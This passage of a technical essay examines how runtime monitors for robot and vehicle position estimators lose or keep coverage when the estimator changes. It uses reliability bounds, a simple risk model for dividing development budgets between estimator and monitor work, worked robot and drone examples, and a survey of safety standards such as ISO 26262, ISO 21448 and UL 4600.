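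The monitors' AUROC rose almost linearly with the classifier's accuracy on the unfamiliar objects, but the trend was weaker on house numbers and absent on noise. For one classifier, VGG16, the trend on noise reversed. The monitors worked while its accuracy was between 85% and 92% but did worse than guessing on its most accurate version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC still varied by up to 10% on unfamiliar objects and 20% on house numbers. A team therefore can't assume that the monitor works as before just because accuracy hasn't changed.

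An earlier study, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), found similar variation across training methods. Adding altered copies of the training images raised VGG16's accuracy from 86.1% to 91.2%, and the AUROC of a simple confidence monitor from 80.5% to 84.5%. Varying the learning rate as well raised the accuracy to 92.0% but lowered the AUROC to 81.4%.

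These results do not contradict the driving experiment, because the monitors had to recognise fixed sets of unusual images, regardless of which images the classifier got wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should reject the errors of one particular network, so the ideal monitor changes whenever the network does. In their example, brightening the test images reduces a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 55%. If a monitor rejected all the bright images, 45% of its alarms would be correct. If retraining then raised the accuracy on those images to 90%, only 10% of the same alarms would be correct. A better network can therefore increase false alarms even if the monitor's decisions stay the same.

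### How better filters affect an innovation test

An improved Kalman filter can make an innovation test more sensitive. The corridor robot's 99% test rejects innovations above 0.39 m. If better wheel sensors halved the prediction's standard deviation, the limit would fall to 0.22 m, and the test could detect smaller faults in the range sensor.

Correcting an overconfident covariance can instead make the monitor less sensitive to faults. Suppose a filter predicts innovations with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and a fault produces one of 1.4 m. The NIS is 7.8, above the 99% limit of 6.63, so the test raises an alarm. The team then finds that the real standard deviation is 1 m and corrects the noise settings. The same innovation now has a NIS of 2.0 and raises no alarm. The correction makes the reported uncertainty more accurate and false alarms rarer, but the monitor now misses the fault.

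### A monitor that may be free of faults

Multiplication is valid if the second factor is the probability that the monitor contains any fault, rather than the share of failures it misses. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2009) shows this for systems like the one that protects the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK. That system pairs about 100,000 lines of software with a much simpler hard-wired system, and either can shut down the reactor. The hard-wired system is simple enough that someone could plausibly claim it has no design faults, which nobody could plausibly claim about the software.

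Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails when the plant needs it. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. Then

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex system does.
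3. The simple system either has a fault or does not, whatever the current situation. Once p_A is known, the presence of a fault gives no further information about whether the complex system will fail this time, so the two probabilities multiply.

Step 3 does not work for coverage, because a difficult situation can make an estimator fail and its monitor miss the failure.

In practice, an assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared faults, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C and 10⁻³ for each of the other two:

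10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Shared faults make up about 90% of this total, so making the complex system ten times more reliable would only reduce the total to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

When a monitor watches a continuously running system, the bound is a rate. The delivery robot's estimator fails 0.04 times an hour. If a monitor had a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ undetected failures an hour, plus those from parts the estimator and monitor share, such as a sensor. Halving the estimator's failure rate would halve the 4 × 10⁻⁵ term, whichever failures the team removed.

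### Why most estimator monitors do not qualify

Littlewood and Rushby expect such a monitor to be very simple, with a formal specification and a mathematical proof that the program meets it. Engineers should also test the monitor thoroughly. A single failure in the final tests means the monitor is not perfect, so p_B becomes 1 and the bound is no better than for the estimator alone.

Statistical monitors, such as the jitter monitor for drones, are already imperfect by this standard because they are known to miss failures. They can still be useful, but a team has to measure their coverage for each version of the estimator.

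A program without bugs also helps only if it checks the right property. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, so it reset a data bus, which blanked the main instrument displays for a while. The program worked as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Similarly, a correctly programmed innovation test can still miss a slow drift.

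The bound therefore applies only to failures that violate the checked property. Suppose that in 5 of the robot's 40 failures, the estimator stops producing a position. A simple timer that raises an alarm after half a second without output might qualify as possibly perfect. If the timer has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, it would miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ of these failures an hour, apart from those due to shared faults. The other 35 failures would still need a different monitor.

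Learned monitors are even less likely to qualify. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that a perfect neural network is unlikely for any real application, because engineers can't specify its task completely and failures are too easy to find. A monitor could make a network safe by rejecting every input, but the system would then be useless.

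Bensalem and colleagues instead propose a monitor with a statistical guarantee. It sorts the network's recorded internal features into regions where the network's decisions were good or bad, and accepts a new decision only if its features fall in a good region. They aim to show, at a stated confidence, that the error probability stays below a limit in the conditions of use. Both the regions and the error probability depend on the network, so a retrained network needs a new analysis.

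### Retesting the pair

A team should retest the estimator and monitor together after each change to either, including changes to noise settings or alarm thresholds. A quick first step is to replay the same recordings with the old and new versions and compare their failures one by one. The table gives an example for a new version of the delivery robot's estimator.

| | Old failures removed | New failures added |
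|---|---|---|
| Caught by the monitor | 18 | 2 |
| Missed by the monitor | 4 | 6 |

The total number of failures falls from 40 to 26, but the number undetected rises from 20 to 22, provided the monitor responds to the remaining old failures as before. If coverage had stayed at 50%, only 13 would have gone undetected. The six new undetected failures are the most urgent to investigate, even though the estimator has improved overall.

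Some monitors also need rebuilding when the estimator changes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* divides monitors into those that check operating conditions, those that detect unfamiliar inputs, and those that detect a particular model's errors. A rule that allows driving only in daylight can stay the same when a network changes. A detector of unfamiliar images may need new reference features, and a classifier trained on the old network's errors needs new examples. Even a monitor that needs no rebuilding needs retesting. The lidar monitor in the driving experiment used none of the driver's sensors and still lost coverage.

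If the estimate influences where the vehicle goes, the final test needs drives or simulations as well as replay, because the recordings show only the routes that the old version took. In these tests, the vehicle must act on the new estimate and the monitor must be able to trigger the real fallback. For the delivery robot's permitted rate, they must again run for about 3,000 hours without an undetected failure. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that joint testing is much more work than testing the parts separately. A team can reduce the work by replaying recordings after every change and running the full test only after several changes.

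## Dividing the development budget

Testing an estimator and its monitor together can take thousands of hours, and it draws on the same budget as improvements to either part. A team therefore has to choose which work to do next. Surveys of developers give only indirect evidence of how teams choose.

### What surveys show about current practice

In January 2015, Wienke and Wrede asked robotics developers, most of them university researchers, how they divided their development time (*Results of the Survey*, 2017). The 61 people who completed the survey spent most of that time on functional components and on architecture and integration. The questionnaire had no category for monitoring, so any time spent on it was counted under the other categories. To watch a running robot, the participants mainly used visualisation tools and rarely used automatic fault detectors.

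*Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) surveyed people who build service robots about how often they do each kind of work. 99% write code always or very often, 88% run real-world experiments that often, and 79% test and simulate that often. Only 49% work that often on requirements, which would include setting an alert limit and a permitted failure rate.

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey in which 40% of respondents came from the space industry. Of the 36 people who answered a question about verification, 83% had verified the software's performance, 61% its robustness and 56% its safety. The most common runtime monitoring method was checking that variables stayed within their allowed ranges.

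These results suggest that performance gets more attention than safety, but they do not measure spending. A team that spent a week verifying performance and a year verifying safety would have ticked both boxes. The data are also old, and in 2019 only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning.

### Did benchmarks draw research away from uncertainty?

Sansoni and Tosetti argue that SLAM researchers gradually stopped checking their covariances as they moved from filters to optimization over whole trajectories. Lu and Milios, who helped start this move in 1997, weighted each measurement by a covariance but admitted that their assumptions about it were "probably difficult to justify". In 2011, the free software library g2o made optimization easy. Its users supply the weights, and the software runs the same way whether those weights come from measured sensor errors or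 guesswork.

TUM RGB-D for indoor robots and KITTI for cars, the two benchmarks that made trajectory error the standard score, appeared in 2012. According to Sansoni and Tosetti, uncertainty plots and chi-squared consistency tests then became rare in research papers. Technical limits did not force this change, because a smoothing method called iSAM could already compute exact covariances while the robot was running.

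Their quantitative evidence is a single graph of the yearly share of publications that mention filters, optimization, or uncertainty and covariance. After 2010, the share for optimization rises and the share for uncertainty falls.

The graph is weak evidence that researchers did less work on uncertainty, because it shows shares and the paper gives no counts. If a field grew from 500 papers a year to 2,000 while the share mentioning uncertainty fell from 40% to 20%, the number of such papers would double from 200 to 400. The vocabulary may also have changed. Papers on Kalman filters have to mention the covariance because it is part of the algorithm, while papers on optimization can describe the same quantity as an information matrix or a weight.

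The graph also cannot show that benchmarks caused the decline. The decline starts after 2010, and the g2o software appeared in 2011, a year before the benchmarks, so g2o could explain it just as well.

Better evidence supports the narrower claim that accurate estimators often lack a usable measure of their own reliability. The lidar filters on Oxford Spires were accurate to a few tenths of a metre but hugely overconfident. Lanegger and colleagues reviewed the literature on robust estimation and judged health monitoring underdeveloped, with only a few papers on detecting failures with unmodelled causes. This evidence comes from published research, and companies may divide their budgets differently.

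### The case for improving the estimator first

Preventing a failure is better than detecting it, because a detected failure still interrupts the task. A better estimator can also increase availability by reducing the protection level, whereas a monitor's false alarms reduce availability.

An alarm is also of little use if the vehicle, like the Schiaparelli lander, cannot respond to it. Money spent on a more sensitive monitor is wasted until the vehicle has a fallback.

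The main reply is that a better estimator may prevent only failures that the monitor already catches, as happened in the 2022 driving experiment. The argument about protection levels has a similar limit, since a smaller bound doesn't help on a route where the vehicle is already allowed to operate everywhere. The lack of a fallback is a reason to build one. Slowing down is enough for many ground robots, and even an alarm that triggers no response can mark recordings for engineers to review.

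### The case for building the monitor first

Engineers can remove only the failures they know about. Ferreira and colleagues argue that preventing, removing and forecasting faults before deployment is often not enough for machine-learned perception, because nobody can test it in every condition in which it will operate. In the 2019 survey, an uncertain environment caused moderate or major difficulties for 57% of the autonomous components.

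Deliberate interference is an extreme example. Sansoni and Tosetti describe spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals that gradually pull an aircraft's position estimate off course. An estimator that follows those signals precisely will give the wrong position, and its trajectory error on a benchmark does not reveal the problem.

However, engineers also design monitors for the failures they can imagine. Schiaparelli's engineers designed its check to catch a faulty radar, and ispace's engineers designed their lander's altitude check to catch a faulty rangefinder. A general check, such as a comparison with a second sensor, will catch some unforeseen failures, but nobody can measure its coverage of failures that have not happened yet.

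Monitors could also reduce the testing an estimator needs. To show with 95% confidence that an estimator fails less than once in 100 million hours, a team would need about 300 million hours without a failure, equivalent to one car driving continuously for 34,000 years. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes only about 30,000 failure-free hours, and a monitor could in principle catch enough of the remaining failures to meet the stricter target.

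But that monitor must miss no more than one failure in 10,000. To demonstrate this, the team would need to see it catch about 30,000 independent failures without a miss, which would take 300 million hours at one failure per 10,000 hours. The monitor therefore reduces testing only if the team can provoke realistic failures or prove that the monitor is correct.

A third argument is that work on accuracy brings diminishing returns. The lidar estimator described earlier had a normal error of 9 cm, but one estimate in 1,000 came from a bad scan match with a typical error of 30 cm. If engineers cut the normal error to 7 cm, the benchmark score improves by about a fifth, but the share of errors above the alert limit of 0.55 m stays at one in 15,000, because nearly all errors that large come from bad matches.

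This is a good argument against working to improve average accuracy, but estimator work can also target the bad matches. Halving their number would halve the dangerous errors and barely change the benchmark score. Estimators also have plenty of room to improve outside the benchmarks. Sansoni and Tosetti cite comparisons in which leading SLAM systems broke down on farms, where leaves move in the wind and crop rows all look alike.

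The best way to divide the budget between accuracy and monitoring depends on which failures remain, how many of them the monitor misses, and how much harm an alarm does. These differ between vehicles, so neither side's arguments settle the question for all of them.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration. It adds up the expected harm over a period of operation:

risk = m L (1 − c) + h (f + L c)

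L is the number of estimator failures in the period, c is the monitor's coverage and f is the number of false alarms. m is the average harm from a missed failure, including those that cause no accident. h is the harm from an alarm, which is the same for true and false alarms because the vehicle goes into its fallback either way.

In 1,000 hours, the delivery robot has 40 failures. The monitor catches 20 of them and raises 200 false alarms. We count a stop as one unit of harm and a missed failure as 100. The 20 missed failures and 220 stops then give a risk of 100 × 20 + 1 × (200 + 20) = 2,220 units.

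Preventing a failure that the monitor misses saves 100 units, while preventing one that it catches saves only 1. The table compares three possible projects. As before, half of the failures are sensor dropouts, most of which the monitor catches, and half are slow drifts, most of which it misses.

| Project | Cost | Missed | Caught | False alarms | Risk | Reduction per month of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
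| None | – | 20 | 20 | 200 | 2,220 | – |
| Estimator: halve both types of failure | 3 months | 10 | 10 | 200 | 1,210 | 337 |
| Estimator: remove all the dropouts | 3 months | 18 | 2 | 200 | 2,002 | 73 |
| Monitor: catch ten more drifts | 2 months | 10 | 30 | 400 | 1,430 | 395 |

Both estimator projects halve the number of failures. Halving both types of failure reduces the risk by 1,010 units, but removing the dropouts reduces it by only 218 because it also lowers the coverage from 50% to 10%.

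The monitor project gives the largest reduction per month, so the team should do it first and then recalculate, because each project changes the value of the others. Once the monitor catches 30 of the 40 failures, halving both types is worth only 172 units a month.

The ranking also depends on the assumed ratio of the harm from a missed failure to the harm from a stop. If this ratio were below 65, halving both types of failure would be a better investment than the monitor, because the monitor's 200 extra false alarms would offset more of its benefit. A team rarely knows the ratio well, but it may know whether it is above or below 65.

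The model also shows when a monitor is worth having at all. Without one, the risk is m L. A monitor reduces it only if

L c / (f + L c) > h / m

The left side is the monitor's precision. For the delivery robot, 9% of the alarms are correct and h / m is 1%, so the monitor is clearly useful. The same test applies to a change in sensitivity, using only the additional alarms. The monitor project adds 210 alarms, of which 10 are correct, so the precision of the added alarms is 4.8%, also above 1%.

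### A weak estimator

A new warehouse robot fails 400 times in 1,000 hours, or once every two and a half hours. This is not unusual for a research system, since many participants in the survey by Wienke and Wrede reported average times between failures of minutes to a few hours. The robot's monitor catches half of the failures and raises 200 false alarms. With the same harms as before, the risk is 20,400 units. The two projects in the table cost the same.

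| Project | Missed | Caught | False alarms | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 | 20,400 |
| Estimator: remove 60% of failures of every type | 80 | 80 | 200 | 8,280 |
| Monitor: raise coverage to 75% | 100 | 300 | 300 | 10,600 |

Improving the estimator is better here because many early failures have simple causes that are cheap to fix, such as a wrong time stamp or a badly calibrated camera. The estimator work also leaves the robot with 280 stops, compared with 600 after the monitor project.

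The estimator project is no longer the better choice if it mostly removes failures that the monitor already catches. Suppose the 240 failures it removes include all 200 that the monitor catches. The 160 remaining failures then all go undetected, and the risk is 16,200 units. The estimator project comes out ahead only if the monitor misses at least 97 of the 240 failures that the project removes.

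### A mature estimator with a weak monitor

After years of work, another robot fails only four times in 1,000 hours. Its monitor catches 30% of the failures and raises 20 false alarms, so the risk is about 301 units. The remaining failures have many different causes, and three months of work on the estimator would remove only a tenth of them, reducing the risk to 273. The same three months of work on the monitor could double its coverage to 60% and its false alarms to 40. That would reduce the risk to 202, so improving the monitor is the better choice.

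The estimator project would reduce the risk by more than the new monitor if the monitor raised more than about 110 false alarms. It would also do so if it removed more than 35% of the failures, which is possible if one cause accounts for half of them.

The team may struggle to find out whether the new monitor is better, because at four failures per 1,000 hours, collecting 40 failures for a comparison takes 10,000 hours. A mature estimator makes the monitor more valuable but also harder to test, so part of the monitoring budget has to go into provoking failures and running replays.

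### A vehicle with a dangerous fallback

A drone that inspects buildings in a city lands immediately when its monitor raises an alarm. A landing in a busy street can injure someone, so we set its harm at 20 units, a fifth of the harm from a missed failure. In 1,000 hours, the estimator fails ten times. The monitor catches six of these failures and raises 30 false alarms.

| Change | Missed | Caught | False alarms | Harm per alarm | Risk |
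|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 30 | 20 | 1,120 |
| Disable the automatic landing | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| Remove a fifth of the estimator's failures | 3.2 | 4.8 | 30 | 20 | 1,016 |
| Make the monitor more sensitive | 2 | 8 | 60 | 20 | 1,560 |
| Make the monitor stricter | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 800 |
| Make the landings safer | 4 | 6 | 30 | 5 | 580 |

The drone is safer without its automatic landing, because only 17% of the alarms are correct, which is less than h / m (20%). Making the monitor more sensitive would be the worst choice, even though it would halve the number of missed failures. Improving the fallback would reduce harm the most. For example, the team could plan routes that always have clear ground nearby, so that a landing does a quarter as much harm.

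Safer landings also change what the team should do next. The more sensitive monitor reduces the risk only when the harm per alarm is below 6.25 units, and it reduces the risk more than the estimator project does only below about 3.6 units. At 5 units, improving the estimator is still the better next step.

The model treats every failure and every alarm as equally harmful. A real analysis should use separate terms for a failure over a road and one over a field. The model also assumes that coverage stays the same as false alarms increase, which is too optimistic if a person has to respond to the alarms.

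### What the standards require

Safety standards limit how a team can divide its budget, but they do not apply to every vehicle. In the 2019 survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, only 24% of the systems had gone through a certification process.

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018) sets the standard's requirements for software development, from specifying safety requirements to architecture, verification and testing. ISO confirmed this edition as current in 2024 and has marked it for revision. The standard does not cover the system's nominal performance, so a lower average error does not help a team meet it. If the estimator and the monitor are both safety-related, both need this work, and that part of the budget is fixed before the team divides the rest.

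A third edition of ISO 26262 is under way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, which covers production and operation, is at the working draft stage. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted a release in 2027.

**ISO 21448** covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), has been due for revision since October 2025. It lists causes such as failing to perceive the surroundings correctly, or combining sensor data using rules that fail in some conditions. The standard applies to systems ranging from simple driver assistance to full automation, and it would cover most of the estimator failures described so far if they happened in a car.

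The standard calls a weakness in one component a single-point insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point insufficiency if it does so only in combination with a weakness in another component. Drift in an estimator while the vehicle is in a tunnel would be a single-point insufficiency if the estimator had no monitor. With a monitor, the drift leads to a hazard only if the monitor also fails to detect it.

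ISO 21448 also requires an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and has separate clauses on evaluating known and unknown scenarios. A team therefore cannot spend its whole budget on fixing failures it has already found. The measures listed in the standard include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing control to someone else.

Developers can also restrict the vehicle's operation instead of improving the estimator or the monitor. Suppose 16 of the delivery robot's 40 failures happen in one underpass, and the monitor catches half of those 16. Routing the robot around the underpass would take perhaps a week and reduce the risk from 2,220 to 1,412 units. If the detour is acceptable, this is better than every project in the robot's table.

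**UL 4600** covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it may be useful for a delivery robot that the ISO standards for road vehicles do not cover. The latest edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It requires a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

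Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement and then lists points to consider, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told the magazine that "you can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". The team has to choose the design and justify it. UL points out that an autonomous product has no human operator to deal with faults, so a safety case based only on the estimator's accuracy would have an obvious gap.

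The final draft of **ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with both sides of the budget, with sections on limiting how often a network produces wrong outputs and on architectural measures that control the consequences. It also has a long section on data, from safety analysis of a dataset to its maintenance. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists a proposal for a separate part on definitions and concepts.

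A single vehicle may need several of these standards. The table applies ISO's overview of their scopes to four causes of a wrong position.

| Cause | Main standard |
|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts the estimate | ISO 26262 |
| A smooth tunnel leaves the lidar without a reference | ISO 21448 |
| A neural network matches the wrong pixels in the dark | ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 |
| An attacker exploits a weakness in the vehicle's software | ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity |

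The scopes of these standards describe risks to control and evidence to provide, not how to divide a budget. A team can choose its own split if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A procedure for dividing the budget

The budget should first fund a minimum for the estimator, the monitor, and the fallback. The estimator has to be accurate enough for the vehicle to operate on most of its route, and the team has to know how the estimator's errors compare with its reported covariance. The monitor should raise an alarm when the estimator produces no output, when a value is physically impossible, or when the estimator keeps rejecting a sensor. These checks are cheap. The fallback must be tested. The minimum also includes any work needed to meet the applicable standards and the permitted rate of missed failures. A project that exceeds that rate is unacceptable even if it lowers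 the total risk, which may rule out disabling the drone's automatic landing.

**2. The money for failure data should come from a shared budget.** The engineers working on accuracy and those working on monitoring both need recordings of failures, a reference trajectory for at least some of them, and labels for their causes. Neither group has a strong reason to pay for this alone.

The weak warehouse robot shows what such data are worth. Its monitor project reduces the risk by 9,800 units. Its estimator project reduces it by 12,120 if it removes missed and caught failures equally, but by only 4,200 if it removes all the caught ones. If the team thinks the two outcomes equally likely, the estimator project reduces the risk by 8,160 on average, so the team should choose the monitor. If the team first replays old failures with a prototype of the new estimator and finds out which outcome to expect,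 it can pick the better project in either case. The average reduction is then 10,960, which is 1,160 units, or 12%, more than from always choosing the monitor.

**3. The team should compare specific projects.** "More accuracy" and "more monitoring" are too vague to compare. For each project, the team should estimate the cost and how many missed failures, caught failures and false alarms would remain. The projects compared should include safer fallbacks and restrictions on where the vehicle operates.

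The estimates will be rough. A monitor that caught 20 of 40 failures could have a true coverage of 34% to 66%, which puts the delivery robot's risk between about 1,600 and 2,850 units. The team should repeat the comparison with values from both ends of these ranges. If the same project comes out ahead each time, the team doesn't need better estimates. Otherwise, it should next fund the measurement that would decide between the projects.

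**4. The team should review the split after each release.** It should update the coverage using replays of the old and new versions and data from vehicles in operation. ISO added a clause on the operation phase to ISO 21448 in 2022 and gives field monitoring of incidents as an example. With the updated coverage, the team can recalculate the risk and choose the next project. A fixed split, such as a quarter of the budget for monitoring, would not account for what the last release changed.

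**5. Look for signs of spending too much on one side.**

| Too much on the estimator | Too much on the monitor |
|---|---|
| The average error keeps falling, but the number of missed failures does not | Most correct alarms have the same known cause, which nobody has fixed |
| The protection level was already below the alert limit on nearly the whole route | The precision is below h / m |
| New versions mainly remove failures that the monitor already caught | New checks only catch failures that an older check already caught |
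| Nobody can give the monitor's coverage for the current version | The vehicle responds to a new alarm in the same way as before, or not at all |
| Gains on a benchmark are smaller than the differences between sites | The team has too few failures to tell whether the latest monitor is better |

A single sign is a reason to investigate before moving money. For example, the number of missed failures may stay constant because the vehicles have started driving in harder places, in which case the estimator may have improved. The replays from step 4 would show whether this has happened.
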